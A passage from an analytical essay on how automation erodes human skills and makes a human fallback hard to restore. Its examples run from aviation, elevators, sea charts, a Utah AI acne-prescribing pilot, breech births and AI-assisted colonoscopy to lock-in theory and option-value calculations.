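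### Autopilots at high altitude

Lobel supports a duty to automate with an aviation rule about cruising altitude. Jets above 29,000 feet used to keep at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters are less precise in thin air. Starting over the North Atlantic in 1997, aviation authorities reduced this to 1,000 feet for aircraft with accurate altimeters and a system that holds altitude automatically. The change created six extra cruising levels, which saved fuel and reduced delays.

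This rule keeps pilots in the loop, although Lobel describes it as a "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule for the riskiest conditions in commercial aviation, and also mentions harsh weather. The rule does require automation, with good reason, because an autopilot can hold a steady altitude for hours better than a person can. But the pilots stay on board, select the altitude, compare the altimeters and can disconnect the autopilot.

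Under the rule, pilots tell air traffic control if the automation fails or if severe turbulence prevents the autopilot from holding altitude. Controllers then restore the 2,000-foot gap or move the plane out of that airspace. Aircraft without the equipment can still fly at lower altitudes, where they burn more fuel.

So the example supports a narrower claim than Lobel's. Regulators can sensibly require a machine for one part of a job when it does that part better, but this rule never prohibits human intervention. It also has an unusually good fallback, because controllers can give the planes more room and nobody has to match the machine at a rare skill.

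### Elevator operators

Early elevators needed an operator to control the speed, stop level with the floor and work the doors. Push-button elevators were in use around 1900, mostly in smaller buildings, but many passengers distrusted them and large office buildings kept their operators. Some cities also required operators by law.

An opinion piece from The Times, which Human Progress republished in 2025, argues that US cities kept requiring elevator operators for decades after automatic elevators had become safer and cheaper, and that the real aim was to protect jobs. That is plausible, because a requirement can stay in place after it is no longer needed when people's wages depend on it. But the piece gives no accident figures, and the date when automatic elevators became safer matters because requiring an operator was a reasonable precaution before builders had reliable door locks and automatic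 levelling.

In September 1945 about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers went on strike in New York. More than a million people could not get to work normally, and the strike lasted almost a week before the governor persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. The strike gave building owners a reason to automate that was unrelated to accidents, because a single labour dispute could stop elevators across the city. Otis installed elevators without operators in a large Dallas office building in 1950, and other owners followed over the next two decades. Emergency telephones and doors that reopened on contact helped reassure passengers.

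No general ban ended the job of elevator operator, and a few buildings still employ one. Losing most operators did little harm to safety, because almost anyone can quickly learn to run an elevator and people can use the stairs when it breaks down. The operators lost their livelihoods, but the job's decline was not much of a safety ratchet.

The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that remained in 2010. Elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared largely because of automation. This is some evidence that machines seldom eliminated an occupation completely, at least before modern AI. The count understates the losses, though, because broad census categories can hide the end of a small specialty such as flight engineering.

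### Paper sea charts

Rules can also stop requiring the materials that a human practice depends on. IMO rules that took effect in stages between 2012 and 2018 required most large ships on international voyages to install an electronic chart system. A ship with an approved system and an adequate backup, such as a second independent unit, no longer has to carry paper charts. Without them, its officers have little reason to plot positions by hand.

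The safety argument for electronic charts is sensible. They show the ship's position continuously, can warn of shallow water and are easy to update, whereas an officer has to correct a paper chart by hand. But electronic charts can also fail in ways that paper charts don't. In 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground on a sandbank in the Dover Strait after its crew planned a route straight across it. They had set up the electronic system badly, and its audible alarm wasn't working. A second unit may not help with mistakes like these, and faulty satellite data could make both units show the wrong position at once.

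The US chart agency, NOAA, began withdrawing its traditional paper charts in 2021 and finished by early 2025. Sailors can still print charts from its electronic data with a free online tool, so the United States has kept a partial paper fallback at little cost. Britain's Hydrographic Office, whose paper charts ships use worldwide, announced in 2022 that it would stop producing them by the end of 2026. After users said they needed more time, it postponed the withdrawal until at least 2030.

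Britain could easily postpone the withdrawal of paper charts because one public office makes them and users knew whom to ask. Nobody could similarly postpone the removal of flight engineers once dozens of airlines had bought two-pilot aircraft. But keeping paper charts available doesn't keep ships' officers in practice, and a chart is a poor fallback for an officer who hasn't fixed a position by hand since college.

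### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether it can relax the requirement for a doctor in a small part of medicine. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

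Other accounts differ on some details. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and at least 10% of cases are checked monthly in the final stage. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the same figures, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. A new fault could go unnoticed for several weeks longer with monthly checks than with weekly ones.

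The risks are low by design. Patients must be adults with mild or moderate acne. They answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must refuse or refer some people, including anyone who is pregnant. Patients can contact a doctor at any time. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed mandatory referrals and written permission from the state.

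The design should catch a system that is plainly bad or often ignores its own exclusions, but it is less likely to catch moderate problems. If the state judged the 95% target on 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% about 6% of the time. A serious harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Problems in small groups are even harder to see. If the AI was wrong for a fifth of patients with very dark skin, and five of the first 100 patients were in that group, it would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right.

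In the final stage, suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake in one of every 500. A 10% sample has only an 18% chance of including that mistake in a given month, but a 91% chance over a year. Physicians also review every reported side effect, so they should find harm sooner when patients notice it. They are most likely to miss mistakes that patients don't notice, such as treating a rash that merely looks like acne.

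Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of good treatment, because it misses any mistake the AI and the doctors share, and the AI loses marks when it is right and they are wrong. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better than they would with an ordinary doctor, or with no treatment because the wait was too long. The comparison with no treatment matters because Utah justifies the pilot partly as a way to improve access. Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices.

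Utah does specify how to reverse a stage. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. This immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the programme to full physician review. The state can also end the agreement at any time. The agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the normal rule applies again when it ends. Keeping the AI therefore requires a new decision, whereas ship radio officers would have needed a new treaty amendment to get their jobs back.

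The programme is weakest at guarding against a gradual decline in agreement. In its published answers, the state office requires 95% agreement to move forward but gives no figure at which falling agreement would send the programme back. The advocacy group Public Citizen also objects to pilots that start with full review and then relax it, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Every prescription still goes out under a physician's licence, but in the final stage that physician may never have looked at most of the cases.

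An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows that oversight can become stricter. In April 2026, a letter from the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, but the state changed its terms. Doctors originally had to check 250 prescriptions in total before the AI could act alone, and now they must check 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list.

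Restoring full review would require enough doctors as well as a rule. Suppose the acne service grew to 10,000 prescriptions a month and each review took three minutes. Checking a 10% sample would take one doctor about 50 hours a month. If two doctors again had to approve every prescription, reviews would take 1,000 hours a month, which is work for about six full-time doctors. The company could probably hire them today, or stop accepting new patients and send existing ones to other clinics. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the service to teenagers as young as 13 and sees promise for AI in treating urinary infections and flu. If many such services grew at once, they might all be relying on the same spare doctors to restore full review.

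## How skills fade once machines take over

A rule that brings doctors back to check a machine helps only if those doctors can still do the work well. People usually get worse at tasks they seldom practise, which can then become a new argument for replacing them.

Suppose doctors miss 10 cases of a disease in every 1,000, and a machine misses 8. A hospital gives the machine most of the work. A few years later, the doctors are out of practice and miss 14. The gap has tripled, from 2 to 6, although the machine has not improved. The case for taking away the doctors' remaining patients now looks much stronger, and doing so would leave them with even less practice.

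Four of those six extra misses happen only because the hospital moved the work to the machine. They matter if the hospital has to switch back to doctors tomorrow, because patients would then face the higher rate. But a hospital deciding how to work over the next twenty years should compare the machine with doctors in regular practice, who miss 10.

Skill depends on how many cases each person sees, so the feedback isn't inevitable. Suppose 50 doctors share 5,000 cases, or 100 each, and a machine takes over 90% of the cases. If all 50 doctors share the remaining 500, each sees 10. If five doctors take them all, each still sees 100 and probably stays good, though the hospital now has five capable doctors instead of 50. A rising miss rate also doesn't always mean that doctors have lost skill, because if the machine takes the easy cases, they will miss a larger share of the harder cases that remain.

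### Breech births after the Term Breech Trial

Obstetrics has the fullest example of a skill that faded after a safety finding, although the replacement was an operation, not a machine. In 3–4% of births at term, the baby is breech, with its bottom or feet first. The head comes out last and can get stuck, so a vaginal breech birth needs somebody who knows when to wait and how to free the baby by hand. A planned caesarean avoids the problem.

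The Term Breech Trial, published in 2000, randomly assigned 2,088 women at 121 centres in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth, according to O&G Magazine. The main outcome was the share of babies who died or suffered serious harm around birth. *Is Vaginal Breech Delivery Still a Safe Option?* puts that share at 1.6% (roughly 17 babies) with planned caesareans and 5% (roughly 52) with planned vaginal births.

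Doctors responded quickly, and in the Netherlands the caesarean rate for breech babies rose from 50% to 80% within two months. Molkenboer, Bouckaert and Roumen (2003), in *Recent trends in breech delivery in the Netherlands*, say this accelerated an existing trend, and attribute the speed to legal, psychological and emotional reasons as well as scientific ones. British and American professional bodies soon recommended planned caesareans for all women with a single breech baby at term.

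The change probably saved babies. In the Netherlands, deaths around birth among breech babies fell from 0.35% to 0.18%, and birth injuries fell from 0.29% to 0.08%. *Revisiting the management of term breech presentation* (Carbillon, Benbara and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Denmark, the caesarean rate for these births rose from 80% to 94% between 1997 and 2008, while deaths during labour or soon after birth fell from 0.13% to 0.05%. Other improvements in care may explain part of these falls, but their direction is consistent with the trial.

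If the switch to caesareans explains the whole Dutch fall in deaths, each death avoided took about 180 extra operations. Vlemmix, Bergenhenegouwen and colleagues estimated 338 in *Term breech deliveries in the Netherlands*, using data from 1999 to 2007. Severe complications affected 6.4 Dutch mothers per 1,000 in planned caesareans and 3.9 per 1,000 in attempted vaginal births. At those rates, 338 extra operations would cause nearly one extra severe complication for each death avoided, and a caesarean also raises the risk in the next pregnancy. Many parents would accept that trade, but it is much less one-sided than the comparison of 1.6% with 5% suggests.

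The trial's result looked weaker two years after the births, when the researchers followed up and found no difference between the groups in deaths or delayed development. But they had lost touch with more than half of the families, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

Critics also questioned how well the trial had tested vaginal birth. Some babies in the vaginal group were too large under the trial's rules or had their heads tilted back dangerously, and less skilled obstetricians handled more than 20% of the planned vaginal births. Carbillon and colleagues report that 1.3% of the babies in this group died, compared with 0.08% to 0.37% in 14 other studies in which doctors selected women more strictly. PREMODA, a French and Belgian study that became the most influential later comparison, found death or serious harm in 1.60% of planned vaginal births and 1.45% of planned caesareans,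 a difference that could easily be chance. But doctors and mothers in PREMODA chose the method, so the vaginal group probably contained the safer cases. The original trial may have shown fairly well how safe vaginal birth was in an average hospital in 2000, but not how safe it could be with an expert team.

From 2006, professional bodies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia returned to supporting vaginal breech birth for carefully selected women. By then many hospitals had few staff who could attend one. According to *Breech birth at home* (Fischbein and Freeze, 2018), most American training programmes had stopped teaching the skill, in a decline that began in the 1980s and that the trial accelerated. Many American hospitals also kept their bans. Fischbein, an obstetrician whose hospital banned vaginal breech births in 2010, began attending them in homes and birth centres.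 Of the 50 women with breech babies who went into labour in Fischbein's care, ten had to transfer to a hospital, and one of their babies died.

Canada reopened the option of vaginal breech birth in 2009, and what followed is the best evidence that losing the skill did harm. Vaginal births rose from 2.7% of breech deliveries in 2003 to 3.9% in 2011. Deaths and serious harm among the babies also rose, and were 3.6 times as common in vaginal births as in caesareans before labour. Carbillon and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to return to a practice once clinical skills have declined. That is plausible, but the Term Breech Trial had already found a ratio of about 3, well within the margin of error of the Canadian figure. Dutch results also count against a rapid decline in skill, because outcomes of planned vaginal births there stayed stable after 2000 even though doctors attended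 far fewer of them. However, stricter selection of mothers may have hidden some loss of skill.

A practice can decline even while official advice supports it, as vaginal breech birth did in Belgium. Guidelines in French-speaking Belgium never stopped recommending it for selected women. Yet in 2015 only 10.3% of Belgian breech babies were born vaginally, compared with 25.2% in France, which had very similar guidelines, and 34.5% in Norway. *Vaginal breech delivery* (Vistad, Cvancarova and colleagues, 2013) describes Norway as one of the few Western countries that kept the practice going.

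One Brussels hospital rebuilt its skill in vaginal breech birth by assigning these births to a small team. *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital* (Derisbourg, Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a team of six obstetricians, two of whom still needed supervision, with at least one present at every vaginal breech birth. The share of women who planned a vaginal birth rose from 7% to about half. This was still only about 18 births a year, so each doctor would attend about three, or six if they worked in pairs. If all the hospital's obstetricians had shared the births, none of them would have got much practice. The babies did about as well as before, but the clinic treated only 115 women in the study, too few to rule out an increase in rare, serious harm.

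### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The first direct evidence that AI might erode a medical skill came from Poland in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancer, so this share, the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of their skill.

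Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system then switched itself on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

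The doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI, but the same doctors later found them in only 25.3% on the days with AI. Somebody who looked only at the later months would still conclude that AI improved detection by about three points. If the doctors did get worse, this is a real case of the feedback in the invented example. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it.

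The other possibility is that the patients changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the relevant colonoscopies in the second period. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with and without AI, which could also explain why the AI days fell short of the original rate. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but patients from the waiting lists may have differed in other ways.

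Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. If the clinic was busier, the doctors might well have hurried. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

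Later research has not reproduced the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
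|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. The Norwegian trial also tested something slightly different, because its doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it would be more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability, and a long outage would do less damage than the Polish figures imply.

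*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in detection when doctors performed colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates even improved. However, the experience doctors gained over those years could have hidden some harm. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different problem in the Japanese data. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the detection rate is a misleading measure of skill, because AI can raise it by finding growths that matter little.

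By October 2026, the evidence was still thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. It is also unclear how much experienced doctors gain from this kind of AI. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing measurable, and neither did the experienced examiners in a German randomized trial, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). A hospital with such doctors would have little reason to start handing over work to the systems in these trials.

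### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than doctors have. On a typical flight, they steer by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the plane and read the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument.

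Manual control skills can fade too. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. A long-haul pilot may have thousands of hours in the air but make only a few landings a month, so logged hours can greatly overstate how ready the pilot is to take over.

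The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is the best-known example of pilots failing to take over from automation. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The co-pilots couldn't have practiced this on ordinary flights either, because the separation rule described earlier requires automatic altitude control at that height. The rule is still sensible, but it keeps pilots from regularly practicing a skill they may suddenly need.

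These losses have to be weighed against the roughly 18-fold fall in passengers' risk of death since the late 1970s, which was partly due to automation. Pilots who flew every cruise by hand would probably cause more accidents than they prevented. Since 2013, the US regulator has encouraged airlines to keep pilots in practice. The evidence from aviation supports that policy, but not removing the autopilot.

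### Skills lost and skills never learned

The Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. If they did get worse, they had a high standard to return to, and a few weeks without AI might have been enough to get them back to it. A doctor who has never attended a vaginal breech birth has to learn the skill from someone who has it and who sees enough patients to demonstrate it.

Studies of deskilling usually follow experienced people, because researchers need to compare their performance before and after a machine is introduced. These studies can miss the bigger loss, which comes from new staff never learning to work without the machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that veterans fall from 90% to 85% on some test after ten years with a machine, while new staff who have always worked with it score 60% without it. When veterans make up nine-tenths of the staff, the average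 is 82.5%. When they make up one-tenth, it is 62.5%, even though no individual got worse. The average falls because new staff replace retiring veterans, so a hospital that tested only its veterans would miss most of the decline.

The two kinds of loss can also combine. Froomkin and colleagues expect medical schools to stop hiring people to teach a specialty when its jobs disappear. As long as some veterans remain, a hospital can ask them to train others. Once they are gone, new doctors would have to rely on books, videos, simulators and colleagues abroad. Carbillon and colleagues consider simulation useful for breech birth training. It can teach the hand movements, but it gives less practice in deciding which mothers should have a caesarean instead.

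### Leaving before the machine arrives

People can also stop learning a skill while there is still plenty of work. This is anticipatory disinvestment, as in the Phoenix illustration, where parents gave up on driving lessons. Somebody who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not compete for a permanent post until 2034, so she has to consider the job market she expects then. If enough students expect machines to take the work, a field can run short of experts even if the machines turn out to be worse than predicted. Losing students in 2026 leaves the field short of experts in the 2030s, when it is too late to train replacements quickly.

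Mathematics may be an early case. In September and early October 2026, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports that 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 open problems on October 6. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that 76.3% expected AI to make an academic post harder to get.

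The survey measures intentions rather than actual departures. A student whose chance of staying dropped from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance dropped to 10%. The invitations spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues call the results an informal temperature check. Still, 70% is a lot of people to change their minds in the same direction within a few months.

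Their written answers suggest several reasons for leaving. Some feared that universities would pay for computing instead of postdocs. One respondent could compete by using AI but didn't enjoy working that way. Others were afraid to spend months on a problem that a machine might solve first. None of these reasons involves safety, since mathematical errors rarely injure anyone. The same thing could happen in medicine or aviation without any ban, lawsuit or regulator's decision, if students believed that one was coming.

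Some of those who stay are learning less. One respondent sometimes asks AI to explain a difficult argument and finds that skipping the struggle means "it gets harder next time I try to do it". Another said an adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left less room to learn things slowly. Beginners often learn from simple work, which is also the easiest to hand to a machine. A third respondent asked professors to keep giving students small projects even when ChatGPT could do them, because one had led to the respondent's own first paper.

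The writer Alberto Romero uses the survey to argue that mathematics could die because people leave it, even if AI does not kill it (*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, 2026). Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They accept that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, but expect mathematicians to turn to understanding, judging and explaining what it produces. They want students to learn both with and without AI, and universities to assess students more through talks, discussion and oral exams. This could preserve much human ability if enough students want that kind of career. Some of the survey's respondents clearly wouldn't, because they were attracted to mathematics by solving problems.

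### Which skills are worth keeping?

Plenty of skills have disappeared without much harm. Few people would pay to keep Morse operators on ships or make office workers practise running an elevator. Keeping a skill takes time and money, and if people are worse than the machine, they also make more mistakes while they practise.

In the invented example, suppose there are 100,000 cases a year and doctors keep 10,000 of them to stay in practice. They miss 10 per 1,000 where the machine would miss 8, so keeping them in practice leads to 20 extra missed cases a year. If the machine then fails for a month, practised doctors miss about 33 fewer cases than unpractised ones, who would miss 14 per 1,000. Practice therefore prevents more misses than it causes only if such failures happen more often than about once every 20 months, assuming the practised doctors could handle the whole month's work. If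 outages are the only concern, the skill is probably not worth keeping.

Now suppose that unpractised doctors would miss 200 cases per 1,000, because nobody had ever taught them the task. The reserve would then prevent nearly 1,600 misses in a month-long failure, and one such failure every 80 years would be enough to justify it. So the decision depends heavily on how badly people do without practice, which hardly anyone has measured. The calculation also leaves out mistakes by the machine that only a practised doctor would notice.

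AI can also improve human skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those with conventional training, although the study covered only six doctors. In the mathematics survey, one student said that AI usually answered questions about a paper without a wait for the next meeting with an adviser. If AI teaches people well enough, the feedback can reverse, and doctors who missed 10 cases might come to miss 9.

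The clearest example comes from the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after programs began to beat the best humans. Players study with the programs but compete without them, so they constantly practise thinking for themselves. Doctors in a hospital that uses AI on every patient can learn from it too, but they don't get to practise working without it.

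## Why a lost human alternative is hard to restore

Training can bring back a lost skill, as it did for the Brussels breech team, but people also need the means to use it. A driver needs an insurer, a car with a steering wheel, and streets with signs that people can read. If all of these have disappeared, a government that wants human drivers again has to restore them at the same time, because each is of little use without the others.

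### Surroundings rebuilt for the machine

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a type of product crowding out what people could do for themselves. Under an ordinary monopoly, such as one company controlling the soft-drink market, a thirsty person has only one brand to choose from but can still drink water. Illich thought cars had created a radical monopoly in Los Angeles by practically ruling out getting around on foot or by bicycle. More car companies would not have made walking or cycling easier, and competition between robotaxi companies could likewise lower fares without making it any easier to drive yourself.

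Illich argued that cars create the distances that people then need cars to cover. In Thailand, families used to carry rice and passengers along canals in their own boats, until builders filled in major canals to make roads. Illich thought car owners could never have competed with the boats without World Bank loans for the roads and new laws that let them take over the canals. Anyone who later wanted to travel by boat would have had to dig the canals again.

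One of Illich's examples is close to a safety ratchet. Mexico set new housing standards to protect buyers from exploitation by builders, but people who built their own homes in their spare time couldn't meet them. In Massachusetts, the share of one-family houses that were self-built fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970, even though tools and materials had improved. Illich blamed unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. But people with rising incomes may have preferred to hire a builder. Illich also did not compare the safety of self-built and professionally built houses.

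A city with only driverless cars would have sensible reasons to rebuild its streets. If the cars could coordinate by radio, the city could remove traffic lights, narrow the lanes and turn car parks into housing. These changes would save money or space, but they would also make it more dangerous for people to drive there. A later council that wanted human drivers back would have to pay for new signals and perhaps demolish some of the housing. Phoenix is a long way from this, because Waymo's cars there still use streets built for human drivers.

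### Growing returns to the common choice

A widely used technology often improves because so many people use it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Brian Arthur, 1983) gives a simple model of this effect. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each choice makes the chosen technology slightly more valuable to later customers.

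Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of customers initially value technology A at $10 and B at $8, while the other half value A at $8 and B at $10. Each new customer adds 10 cents to the value of the technology they choose. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls at random. If A happens to get 21 customers ahead, its lead is worth $2.10, more than the $2 by which the other half prefer B. They then choose A too, and B never gets another customer.

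The winner can be the worse technology, if the loser would have improved faster with the same number of customers. Reversing the result also becomes much more expensive over time. Just after A takes over, a subsidy of slightly more than 10 cents would win back the customers who naturally prefer B. After A gains another 100 customers, the subsidy would have to be more than $10.10. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both options available has little room for error, since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader.

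Arthur's model has two new technologies competing to replace an old one, so it fits human driving imperfectly. Human driving now has the customers, garages and driving schools, and increasing returns protect it, so a robotaxi company has to offer something much better or cheaper to win customers. If most trips become driverless, increasing returns will protect robotaxis instead, and anyone who wants to restore human driving will have to start with few customers and garages.

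Arthur thinks that in the most common real cases, people adopt a technology for good reasons, then conditions change after users and equipment have adapted to it. The QWERTY keyboard reduced jamming in early typewriters, a problem that computers don't have. Arthur mentions reports that a rival layout is 35% faster, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence. It is easier to show that people have stuck with an old choice than to show that they would be better off with another.

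*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in. For example, a student who expects others to leave a field has a reason to leave it early. But even with increasing returns, the less popular option can survive if the gains from extra users level off or if customers' needs differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton. Human driving could similarly survive in places that robotaxis serve badly, such as snowy rural counties.

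### Why officials seldom protect spare capacity

Suppose a mayor keeps a reserve of human drivers and one of them kills a child. Reporters can name the driver, the child and the mayor, and the city's own figures suggest that a robotaxi would have stopped in time. If the mayor closes the reserve instead, nobody is hurt that day. People may die in an outage fifteen years later because the city has no human drivers, but somebody else will probably be mayor by then. The mayor can therefore have a political reason to close the reserve even when closing it makes the city less safe.

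Voters seem to encourage this. In a 2009 study of US presidential elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the governing party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters would probably give even less credit for preparing for a failure that has never happened than for preparing for floods and storms, which they know will return.

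After a disaster, blame can instead push governments to provide human backup. Governments required permanent radio watches after the Titanic sank. A city that had just lost its robotaxis for a week would probably find money for human drivers, but it would still have to wait for them to be trained.

### A higher bar for steps that can't be undone

Economists have a way to measure the value of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked it out in 1974 for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but if it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. If the government will know more about the valley's value in a few years, it could gain by waiting to decide. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this gain because it only compares the expected benefits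 of the two choices today.

That gain is the option value (some economists call it quasi-option value). Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with two periods:

OV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

- OV is the option value.
- θ (theta) is the unknown fact, which the government learns at the start of the second period.
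- B₂(0, θ) is the benefit in the second period if the valley is still wild.
- B₂(1, θ) is the benefit in the second period if there is a dam.
- E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely they are.
- max is the larger of the two quantities in the braces.

The first term is what the government can expect if it learns θ and then chooses. The second is what it can expect if it has to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the new information could not change the decision. The OECD notes that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more.

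Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns this into a decision rule. An irreversible project should go ahead now only if its ordinary net benefit, compared with never doing it, exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to do it later without new information. A project can therefore be worth postponing even though its expected benefits exceed its costs. This reasoning works well for an all-or-nothing choice. When a decision maker can choose how much to do, irreversibility usually still favours caution, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies conditions under which it doesn't.

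### A reserve that costs five lives

Suppose a city is deciding whether to keep a human reserve for a job that a machine does better. The reserve costs 5 lives in each period in which the machine works, because its members practise on real cases. The machine works in the first period but has a probability q of failing in the second. Once the city closes the reserve, nobody can rebuild it in time. These are the invented deaths in the second period:

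| | Machine works | Machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| With the reserve | 5 | 300 |
| Without the reserve | 0 | 1,000 |

Keeping the reserve leads to 5 extra deaths in the first period and, if the machine works, 5 more in the second. If the machine fails, which has probability q, the reserve saves 700 lives. The expected deaths and lives saved are equal when 5 + 5(1 − q) = 700q, so the reserve is worth keeping if q is above about 1.4%.

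So far this is ordinary insurance, because the city learns nothing before the machine fails. Now suppose an inspection at the start of the second period will reveal whether the machine is about to fail. If the machine is sound, the city can close the reserve and avoid the 5 deaths in the second period.

At a failure probability of 1%, the inspection changes the decision. Without the inspection, the city should close the reserve, because keeping it would lead to 12.95 expected deaths and closing it to 10. With the inspection, keeping the reserve leads to 8 expected deaths, 5 in the first period and 3 in the second. If deaths count as negative benefits, the formula gives −3 − (−7.95), an option value of 4.95 lives. Closing the reserve appears to save 2.95 lives if the inspection is ignored, but that is less than the option value, so under Traeger's rule the city should keep it. The other part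 of the rule adds nothing here, because without an inspection the city would still want the reserve in the second period. The inspection lowers the break-even probability from about 1.4% to about 0.7%.

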